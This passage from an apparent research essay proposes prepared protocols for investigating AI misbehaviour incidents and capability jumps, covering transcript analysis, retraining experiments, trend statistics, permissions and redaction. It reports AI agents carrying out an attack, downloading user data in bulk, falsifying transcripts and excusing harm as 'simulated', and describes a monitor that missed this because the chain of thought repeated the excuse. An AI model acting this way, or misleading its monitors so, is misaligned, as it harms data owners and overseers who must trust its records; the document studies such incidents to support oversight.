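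A list of predictions like this is well suited to a dormant protocol. The same explanations recur across incidents (confusion, an impossible task, belief in a simulation, assumed permission, deliberate subversion), so investigators can write down what each would predict before they favor one.

Some cases may not fit either category, though. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was doing harm and explained them away, which is neither plain ignorance nor plain intent. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. UK AISI's experiments also point to mixed causes. Strategic considerations affected models' misbehaviour about as much as clearer or altered instructions did, which the institute reads as partial evidence of genuine misalignment. A protocol should let investigators report a mixture of causes or say that they cannot tell.

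### Looking for causes in training

In the last kind of study, investigators look for where the behaviour came from. They need the training transcripts, the rules that determined rewards, and saved checkpoints of the model. They search the training records for earlier versions of the behaviour, check whether training rewarded it, and then retrain the model with the suspected cause removed. If the study succeeds, it identifies a cause and measures its effect. The usual error is to mistake something that merely accompanied the behaviour for its cause.

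Anthropic searched the records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It found mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's practice runs early in this stage and 2.0% late in it. If the rewards had encouraged biased reasoning, the rate should have risen. Anthropic concludes that its training did not obviously cause the problem, although a falling average could hide a few tasks in which biased reasoning earned rewards.

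The researchers also looked for reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which were closer to the incident. These appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's practice runs, mostly in tasks on mock websites where a flaw blocked the intended solution. Within those tasks, the excuse was much more common early in Mythos 5's training than in any other model Anthropic checked. This is suggestive, but Anthropic says it found no single root cause.

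Retraining gives stronger evidence. Anthropic took a checkpoint from halfway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of tasks that teach a model to respect limits. One type of task was impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra tasks about 2.8.

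This shows that a remedy probably works, but not what caused the problem, because a remedy can succeed without addressing the original cause. METR's ablations would test the cause more directly, since they remove the suspected material. For example, Anthropic could repeat the training without the flawed website tasks.

Researchers can also try to produce the behaviour on purpose. Anthropic built a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its current models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. Rewarding cheating can therefore lead to such an attack. This makes OpenAI's account of its own incident more believable, but only an experiment on OpenAI's training could confirm that account.

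#### One training run is a sample of one

Anthropic nearly tested one of these causes before the incidents. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early tasks about respecting limits, and another without them that was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

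The comparison was limited as an experiment because the versions differed in two ways at once and there was only one of each. Testing a model hundreds of times gives a precise score for that model, but it doesn't show how much the score would vary if the company trained the model again. Researchers need several training runs under each condition to measure that variation.

Few companies will retrain a leading model several times to explain one incident. Branching from a late checkpoint or using a smaller model takes less compute, though a smaller model may never show the behaviour. A protocol could specify the smallest experiment worth running, such as three branches trained with the suspected data and three without, and reserve full retraining for the most serious incidents.

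### Can AI analysts be trusted to read the transcripts?

All four studies rely on AI to do most of the reading, and METR reports several errors in that work. One AI analyst left out a large amount of data when it drafted a graph, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had thought of alerting humans returned ten hits, of which METR judges only three to six to be real. The search for falsified transcripts missed a falsification that METR already knew about, by the agent that had founded the message board.

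When Anthropic tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents, one monitor, itself a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50% when researchers removed the chain of thought and showed it only the messages, actions and results. Mythos 5 had repeated the claim that its surroundings were simulated so often in its chain of thought that the monitor treated it as true.

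Some searches should still include the chain of thought. In the case of the internal research model, the same monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not remarked on the harm. A protocol could run every search with and without the chain of thought and have people read the transcripts where the two results differ.

Researchers can also test classifiers before they need them. They would label a few hundred old transcripts by hand, including some from known incidents, and measure how often the classifier misses a case or raises a false alarm. They can then use these error rates to correct later results. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of other transcripts. If it flags 5% of a new collection, the true rate is about (5 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 3.8%. If it flags 2%, every flag may be a false alarm.

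Anthropic could not check all of its classifiers' output by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a classifier that is too strict will be too strict in both conditions. This is reasonable as long as the change under study does not also affect the classifier. For example, signs that a system is real change what the model writes, which might change how strictly the classifier labels it.

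### What to settle beforehand

| Study | Settle before an incident | Decide afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The number of relevant entries to trace, and the share of activity that the records must cover before anyone draws conclusions | Which records to compare, and which channels the agents used |
| Case-finding | Definitions with borderline examples, hidden test cases, and the miss rate that is acceptable | What the filter looks for, and searches for behaviour nobody expected |
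| Reenactment | Standard conditions (realism, permission, observation, a way to quit), the wording of questions, and the number of restart points and reruns | Where to restart, and any explanation peculiar to the incident |
| Training causes | What would count as rewarding the behaviour, and the minimum number of retraining runs | Which data to remove |

Stopping rules are the easiest part of a plan to neglect. Without them, investigators tend to stop when time runs out or when the results make sense, and an early result that makes sense is hard to give up. Anthropic's first search took about a day and produced a coherent story. A rule against calling a search complete until it had passed a test with hidden cases would have taken some time to follow, but the company could still have disclosed the three incidents it had found and called the search provisional.

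The items on the right depend on what the models do, so investigators need to be free to add to them, as METR did when it found the falsified transcripts.

Investigators can rehearse the whole procedure. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least practise on a real case. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests a more demanding exercise with two models that take the same harmful action, one knowingly and the other by mistake. Investigators would have to produce a report that incriminates only the first. The researchers tried a rough version with a payment task, in which one model deliberately sent money to a lookalike address and the other had been given the wrong address.

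## How could a sudden jump in AI capability be studied to a prepared plan?

Unlike an investigation of misbehaviour, which starts from something a model did, an investigation of a capability jump may start from only a surprising test score. That score may have an ordinary explanation, such as leaked test questions or a larger computing budget, so investigators have to find out whether the jump is real before they ask what caused it. They may also struggle to say when the jump began, because developers use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can test them.

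### How far above the trend?

Researchers can fix a trend in advance and define a jump as a result above its prediction interval. This is the range in which the next result should fall, with a stated probability, if the trend continues. It allows for uncertainty about the trend line and for the ordinary scatter of models around it.

Suppose one leading model appears each quarter, and the last eight scored 101, 102, 109, 112, 116, 121, 122 and 129 on an index of ability. The best-fitting straight line rises by four points a quarter and predicts 132 for the ninth model. The 95% prediction interval is

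132 ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − m)²/S)

Here n is the number of past models (8), and s measures how far their scores typically lie from the line (1.41). The multiplier t is 2.45 for a 95% interval with eight points. The last term widens the interval for predictions far from the existing data. In that term, x is the new model's place in the sequence (9), m is the average place of the old models (4.5), and S is the sum of the old models' squared distances from that average (42). The result is 132 ± 4.4, or roughly 128 to 136.

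A score of 135 from a ninth model would be better than expected, but not a jump. A score of 139 would count as a jump and put the model about five months ahead of the trend, which takes another 1.75 quarters to reach that score.

The calculation assumes that progress on the chosen measure follows a straight line, which can be true of some measures and not others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML V2, so a plan that relied on that measure alone would have missed the change. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

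Using more measures makes false alarms more likely. On each measure, a model that follows the old trend has a 2.5% chance of landing above a 95% interval. With four models a year and five independent measures, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 40%. Real measures overlap, which lowers that figure, but a plan should still require a repeat test on new tasks before the full study starts.

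### Ruling out a false jump

| Check | Rule to fix in advance | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks | Keep several sealed sets, and retire each one after use | Training aimed at the test |
| Same setup | Run old and new models with the same software, tools and instructions | Gains that come from the software around the model |
| Contamination | Compare the gain on public tasks with the gain on sealed tasks of similar difficulty | Memorised answers |
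| Equal compute | Set the same limits on tokens, attempts and spending | Gains from trying harder or more often |
| Highest possible score | Find out how many tasks anyone could solve | A real jump hidden by a test that is too easy |
| Practical effect | Give both models the same real work and budget, and have people confirm the results | Gains that exist only on benchmarks |

Changing the test setup can raise a score more than moving to a newer model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according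 to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

The new model's adapted score is 37 points higher than the old model's standard score. When both models are tested with the same setup, the gain is 7.6 points on the standard setup and 0.1 on the adapted one, where the old model was already close to the maximum score.

Both setups are defensible. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, while the adapted one may be closer to what a customer gets. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for similar settings with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher score does not seem to come from spending more, because GPT-6 Astra's adapted run cost $19,000 and its standard run $26,000. The simplest rule is to run each model on both setups and publish all the scores.

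Sealed tasks guard against another error, which is mistaking prior exposure to the tasks for a gain in capability. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports leading scores only on tasks it keeps private or partly private, to reduce the risk that models have trained on them. Suppose a new model beats the old one by 25 points on public tasks but by only 4 on sealed ones. Most of the apparent jump would probably come from exposure to the public tasks.

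The number of attempts needs the same care. If a model solves a task on one try in five, it has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent tries. Some published hacking benchmarks count a single attempt and others count the best of a dozen or more, so comparing results across the two kinds could show a large jump even if the model's capability had not changed.

### Better at exploiting flaws, but at finding them?

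When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it described a leap in finding software weaknesses and in working out how to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for each skill. For exploitation, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

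This is good evidence of a real advance, although the reviewers drew the trend line after the model had appeared. Two models from rival companies were above the line, which might also mean that the whole field had sped up.

The review found two reasons why some sceptics had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Several early tests had used an older internal version of Mythos Preview, much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Scores on many of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum. The gap became clear only when newer, harder tests came out. A plan could have avoided the confusion by naming the exact version to test and reserving some tasks that no existing model could solve.

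The highest achievable score on a test can be uncertain. The ExploitGym paper, which describes the hacking test from the Hugging Face incident, estimated that only 60–70% of the test's tasks were achievable, so Epoch AI treated 65% as full marks. That may have been too low, because OpenAI later reported that its models had solved 78% of the tasks at least once. Epoch AI's result barely changes with any maximum from 50% upwards. A plan should require a check of how much the result depends on the assumed maximum.

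AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a step up over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages, at a time when AI cyber capabilities were already improving fast. This finding is only partly independent of Epoch AI's index, because the index includes AISI's results.

The evidence on finding flaws is much harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to the companies searching their software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

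Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably comes more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. To test this, researchers would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and the same budget. Reviewers who did not know which model had produced each report would then check whether the flaws were real. The researchers could choose the code and write the rules for confirming a flaw months ahead.

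### When one measure jumps and another does not

The November study of OpenAI's models used pretraining loss (also expressed as log-perplexity), which does not depend on benchmark questions. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how poorly it predicts. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

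Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted the loss with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the breakpoint and 14% a year after it.

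A line whose bend can be placed anywhere will always fit the data at least as well as a straight one. A prepared plan would have specified how much better the fit had to be, or would have tested each new model against a forecast made in 2025. The steep part of the line also covers less than a year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, collects further doubts. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into pieces, with GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the figures to account for the change. The new tokenizer tends to produce longer pieces, each of which is harder to predict. If OpenAI made no correction, the loss before 2026 fell faster than the graph shows, and the ratio of seven is too high. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, though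 Mowshowitz doubts it.

The break could be real but temporary. gw (2026), in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If a backlog of research explains the fall in loss, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up that backlog. A protocol could record that prediction before the next models arrive.

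Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no matching break in two other capability indices, ECI and MCI. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of thought.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so does not affect the loss. A plan would have missed o3 if it tracked only the loss, and might have missed the change of 2026 if it tracked only the indices. It would be safer to let either kind of measure trigger the first checks and to require the final report to explain any disagreement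 between them.

### A step or a faster trend?

A real jump can be a single step, after which progress returns to its old speed, or the start of faster progress. In the numerical example, after a single step to 139, the next two models would score about 143 and 147. If the speed had doubled, they would score about 147 and 155. Because individual models' scores vary by a few points, the first model's score would probably not be enough to tell which had happened.

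METR faced this problem when it studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators worked at Anthropic for just over 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company.

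On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The choice of analysis mattered at least as much as the statistical uncertainty. If a plan fixed one analysis in advance, readers would know that the evaluators had not chosen it after seeing the data, though it might still not be the right one. The plan could also list alternative analyses to report beside it.

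The choice of models is one reason for the spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could argue from public models alone for a single step when the Mythos models appeared, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and preferred a mixture of a step with Mythos and a subsequent trend 1.63 times as steep as before.

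The cause is even harder to establish. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights the point about compute. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because of Anthropic's redactions.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, offers a plausible rival explanation in a reply to METR's assessment. OpenAI's models had roughly doubled their rate of progress in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from reasoning models later. If so, its rate of progress should stay roughly constant after one doubling, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should push the rate up further. METR's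 estimate cannot yet distinguish between these explanations, but results from the next few models might.

### A threshold of two

Some developers set an early warning threshold, a level of capability meant to prompt closer attention before the danger becomes serious. Crossing it could in principle trigger a prepared study, though Anthropic's experience suggests that a numerical threshold alone is not enough.

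Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

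METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

Better measurement would help, though no realistic survey or benchmark could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey on AI use.

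Part of the difficulty is that the same evidence can show more or less than a doubling, depending on the baseline. METR's estimate of 1.9 compares the recent rate of improvement with the rate in an earlier period, while Anthropic's statement compares its research with the same research done without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, it multiplies the earlier rate by only about 1.7. But researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, so the multiple would be higher if measured against no AI at all.

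A protocol can deal with the remaining doubt by stating how to treat an interval that includes the threshold. With a threshold of two, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 activates the study if only the upper end has to reach the threshold, but not if the lower end must reach it too. The first rule makes more sense for starting research, because a needless study on the scale of METR's takes about 28 weeks of one person's time, plus the hours that Anthropic's staff spend helping. A rule that stopped a company from training models would do far more harm when it was wrong, so it might reasonably require stronger evidence.

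### Before the next model arrives

All three studies were late in one way or another.

| Study | Time taken | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI on Mythos Preview | 65 days from Anthropic's announcement to publication | Anthropic had released the successor, Mythos 5, two days earlier |
| Cotra and Denain on pretraining loss | Two days after OpenAI published its data | Nine months had passed since the break in the trend |
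| METR on Anthropic's research | Just over 11 weeks, with publication a week later | Anthropic had published a new model's safety report about halfway through |

The loss study shows that the analysis can be very quick, since its delay came almost entirely from waiting for data that OpenAI already held. A plan could therefore group the questions by how long they take to answer. With sealed tasks and a fixed setup ready, evaluators could probably establish within a week or so whether a score is real, since most of the work is computing. Practical comparisons might take a month. A study of causes on the scale of METR's would usually still be unfinished when the next model came out.

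Evaluators could also start sooner. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. An unexpectedly low loss could alert evaluators before the developer finishes the later stages of training. Kaplan and his counterpart at OpenAI discuss using loss as the basis for limits on development. Such limits would give companies a reason to improve their models in ways that don't lower pretraining loss. A trigger that only starts a study would give them less reason to do so.

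A study that finishes after the next release can still be useful. Epoch AI expected its conclusions to hold for Mythos 5, which was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. If investigators run the new model on the same tasks, they also get the extra data point they need to tell a one-time jump from a faster trend.

The tasks themselves may not stay useful that long. ExploitBench was one of the new tests that made Mythos Preview's lead visible in June. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Whoever maintains the protocol would have to add harder tasks every few months and run the older models on them too, so that the trend can still be measured after models reach the maximum score on the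 old tasks.

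## What would have to be agreed and approved beforehand?

Evaluators with a finished study design still need permission to run the model, read its reasoning and publish what they find. In the OpenAI investigation, the evaluators were still obtaining some of these permissions after the work had begun. A company could grant many of them in advance, in general terms, and leave for later only the decisions that depend on what happened.

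No developer has published a full list of such permissions. The division below is a proposal based on the terms that companies and METR agreed to in 2026 and on ordinary legal practice.

| Permission | Who approves it | What they can grant beforehand | What must wait for the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chains of thought | The developer's research and security leaders | Access to every transcript connected with an incident | Which transcripts those are |
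| Use of the model involved, sometimes with safeguards off | The developer's safety and security leaders | A list of approved investigators and a secure place to run the model | Whether this particular model is safe to run |
| Computing budget | The developer's managers, or the investigator's funders | A minimum budget and processing speed | Any increase |
| Staff interviews | The developer's lawyers, and each employee | A waiver of confidentiality duties and protection from retaliation | Whom to interview, and who needs a lawyer of their own |
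| User and victim data | The developer's privacy lawyers, and the victims for their own records | Rules for masking personal details | The victims' consent |
| Ethics review | A university's ethics board, or an independent one | Standard interviews and work on masked transcripts | Amendments for anything unusual |
| Confidentiality | Lawyers on both sides | A signed agreement covering any future incident | Which third parties need protection |
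| Liability and litigation | The developer's chief lawyer and its insurers | Who pays the investigators' legal costs | Court orders and claims of legal privilege |
| Security | Security teams on both sides | Vetting, equipment and storage rules | Extra precautions for the incident |
| Publication | The developer's leaders and the investigators | The categories of information the developer may remove, and its deadline for doing so | Each individual redaction |

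Most of the decisions that have to wait until an incident occurs concern a particular model, file or person. One official with the authority to decide could settle many of them within days.

### Reading the reasoning and running the model

OpenAI restricted what METR could quote much more than what it could read. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others, marking each paraphrase and using a second mark wherever it was unsure what the agent had meant.

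The marking helps, but exact wording can be evidence. Anthropic found several places where Claude Mythos 5 responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. Such a remark suggests that the model's stated belief in a simulation was not determining what it did, and a paraphrase could easily omit the remark. A sensible number of excerpts is also hard to choose before anyone knows how complicated the incident is. A better standing rule would let investigators quote anything outside an agreed list of secrets.

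Investigators may need to switch off safeguards on both the model they are studying and their AI analyst. OpenAI allowed this for the analyst but had blocked access to the main model.

A company can approve investigators in advance more easily than it can approve a model. Since its own incidents, Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. An investigating team could meet similar requirements before an incident, so that afterwards the company would only have to decide whether the model involved was safe to run.

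The agreements also need to cover outside partners. All four of Anthropic's incidents arose in exercises built by the same outside partner. A developer cannot promise investigators access to a partner's records or staff unless its contract with that partner already allows it.

Computing is expensive enough to need approval. At the rate METR used credits at OpenAI, about $67,000 a day, an eight-week investigation (40 working days) would use about $2.7 million. An investigation that long would probably use credits more slowly, since people have to read the results, but few managers would approve a sum of that size on the spot.

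Before staff can be interviewed, the company mainly has to release them from their duty of confidentiality. Anthropic's September agreement with METR does this for the four incidents. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with a METR team that has had wider access since October, as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. A waiver does not stop employees worrying about blame. Someone who advised against stopping a test that later went wrong might want independent legal advice before talking, because the company's lawyers represent the company.

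### Victims, ethics boards and courts

Victims cannot consent in advance because nobody knows who they will be. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company. Anthropic notified all the affected parties, but notifying a victim does not give Anthropic permission to show the data to outsiders.

Investigators mostly need to know which records the agent took, when it took them and whether it recognised them as real. They seldom need the contents, so a protocol could have staff mask these by default and let investigators ask the victim when they matter. The same caution applies to the names of outside services. METR's report leaves out some of the search terms OpenAI used to find transcripts, because they mentioned services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident. This seems reasonable, as those services had no part in the agreement.

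Universities usually require an ethics review when their researchers interview people or handle identifiable private information, but companies and nonprofits often do not. The ISARIC protocol for emerging infections is a useful model because it had ethical approval for collecting a standard set of data before anyone knew which disease would emerge. An ethics board could similarly approve interview questions, a consent form and rules for masking data in advance, then consider a short amendment once an incident occurs.

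Advance agreement can make litigation harder for the company. In 2020 a US federal court ordered Capital One to give opposing lawyers a security firm's report on the bank's 2019 data breach. The bank argued that its lawyers had commissioned the report to prepare for lawsuits, which can protect a document from disclosure. The court disagreed, partly because the bank already had a contract with the same firm for similar work and would probably have obtained such a report anyway.

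A dormant protocol is a similar contract. A developer that signs one should assume that people suing it may obtain the findings. This matters less when the investigators intend to publish, though the people suing could also obtain their private drafts and notes.

The company could run a separate inquiry under its lawyers' direction, but the frankest analysis might then end up in that protected inquiry. A protocol can limit this risk by requiring the company to give outside investigators the transcripts and logs regardless of the lawyers' inquiry. In American law, privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts.

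Investigators also need protection. Either side in a lawsuit could demand a small nonprofit's notes, and the legal costs could exceed the cost of the investigation. The agreement should specify who would pay those legal costs.

### Keeping the developer's secrets safe

An outside investigator who holds a developer's secrets is a target for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. A developer would still have reason to check an investigator's security, and could do so long before an AI safety incident.

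Some of the rules already exist. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules also matter to a developer's competitors, since the same organisation may work with several developers.

Another precaution is to keep the work on the developer's premises. The investigators did this at OpenAI, and Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and workspace, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. This also lets a company see which files the investigators open and what they ask its AI systems. A protocol could allow the security team to consult logs of this activity only when it suspects a leak, and prevent the people under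 investigation from seeing them.

### What a company may remove from the report

METR had the same payment terms with OpenAI and Anthropic, taking no fee but accepting free use of their models. The terms on access and redaction varied much more.

| Engagement in 2026 | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published in May | Internal models with their chains of thought, and non-public evidence | Each company approved the use of its non-public evidence |
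| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July–August | Six days, about 1,300 transcripts, conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Pace of Anthropic's research, August–October | Just over 11 weeks, about 15 interviews, internal data | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR could disclose this |
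| Anthropic's four incidents, from September | Eight weeks, extendable by agreement; transcripts from outside the incident window; confidential staff accounts | Possibly the October terms below, which cover incidents |
| METR team at Anthropic, from October | Equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic cannot block publication, and can remove only narrow categories of information fixed beforehand |

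The October terms are the closest to what a dormant protocol would need. Сизов quotes Anthropic's examples of the redaction categories: customer data, confidential communications with lawyers, and details of its models' architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. At OpenAI, METR had to negotiate the description of each redaction.

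METR's report on OpenAI begins with a useful safeguard, a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. A company can allow such a statement without revealing secrets, but its value depends on what the investigators consider important. In the four-company pilot, the published report left out several interesting details that supported the key claims, and the redaction statement did not mention them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls the decision about what was relevant to its conclusions subjective.

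Even narrow categories of redaction can cover most of a study if its subject is commercially sensitive. On 27 November a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's study of the company's research. White (2026) replied for Anthropic a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Anthropic refused to give the committee either the full report or the omitted parts. White accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

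The concern about competitors is plausible, given the internal data METR had examined, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to show the full report to a confidential reader. A protocol could name that reader in advance, perhaps a safety institute, which would read the report and confirm publicly that every redaction fitted the agreed categories. The reader would need good security, which the company could also check beforehand.

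An investigation of what agents did would probably lose less to redaction, because its main evidence is transcripts. Redaction becomes a problem again when investigators look for causes in training. Even in its short investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR had to leave out some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents should eventually show how the newer terms work in practice, but its report does not seem to have been published. METR's list of publications did not include one as of 23 November, and its front page did not feature one on 5 December. Eight weeks from any date in September would have run out by late November. The parties may have extended the agreement, or METR may still be writing the report.

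Extensions are a weak point in that agreement because they require Anthropic's consent, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. A protocol could turn that intention into a right, for example by letting the investigators extend their time once without permission.

### Does the company control the result?

Critics of these arrangements argue that a company controls the result if it sets the questions and can remove whatever it wants. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR, by contrast, worries that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting anyone.

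The critics' best evidence is that the agreement put OpenAI's training, safeguards and planned remedies out of scope. METR could therefore make no findings about them, and candour about the other questions does not make up for that.

The companies had much less control over METR's answers to the agreed questions, and METR made criticisms that a company in control of the results would hardly have allowed. It contradicted OpenAI's technical report about the agents' motive, and in May it had criticised Anthropic's February risk report. According to Brinsa, after reading the private version of the August report, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description of the research speedup than "less than two".

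There is still some evidence of subtler influence. METR acknowledges that the risk of deterring companies affected its judgment calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions during the OpenAI investigation. It also revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR stands by its conclusions, and many of the changes may have been improvements, but readers cannot compare the versions.

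METR handled this better when it revised its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It published both the original and the updated review, each with an appendix describing the differences. An incident report could include a similar list of the changes the company requested, with the secrets left out.

Events in 2026 give only limited support to METR's worry that tough terms would deter companies. Anthropic gave METR wider access five months after METR criticised Anthropic's risk report. In October, two months after the Hugging Face report, METR reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which one METR employee and one Redwood employee had found during a three-week search. OpenAI may have agreed to that work before the August report, but it evidently did not end METR's access afterwards.

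Both companies were under unusual pressure, though. From late August, new cases of agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two. Anthropic had also signed the White House accord, in which, by its own account, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Refusing access would have looked bad, but a company with less public attention might have said no.

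Refusals are also hard to count because they often leave no public trace. METR's pilot gave participants a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without publicity. This may have encouraged cautious companies to join, but it also means readers cannot tell whether only the four named companies started or whether another with worse results dropped out.

If a company agrees to the terms before an incident, it does not yet know which redactions it will want, so it has less reason to fight for broad ones. If the contract covers several years or several incidents, investigators also have less need to please the company to get invited back. The contract would need a long notice period, or the company could cancel it as soon as it expected trouble.

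#### Money, friendships and staff

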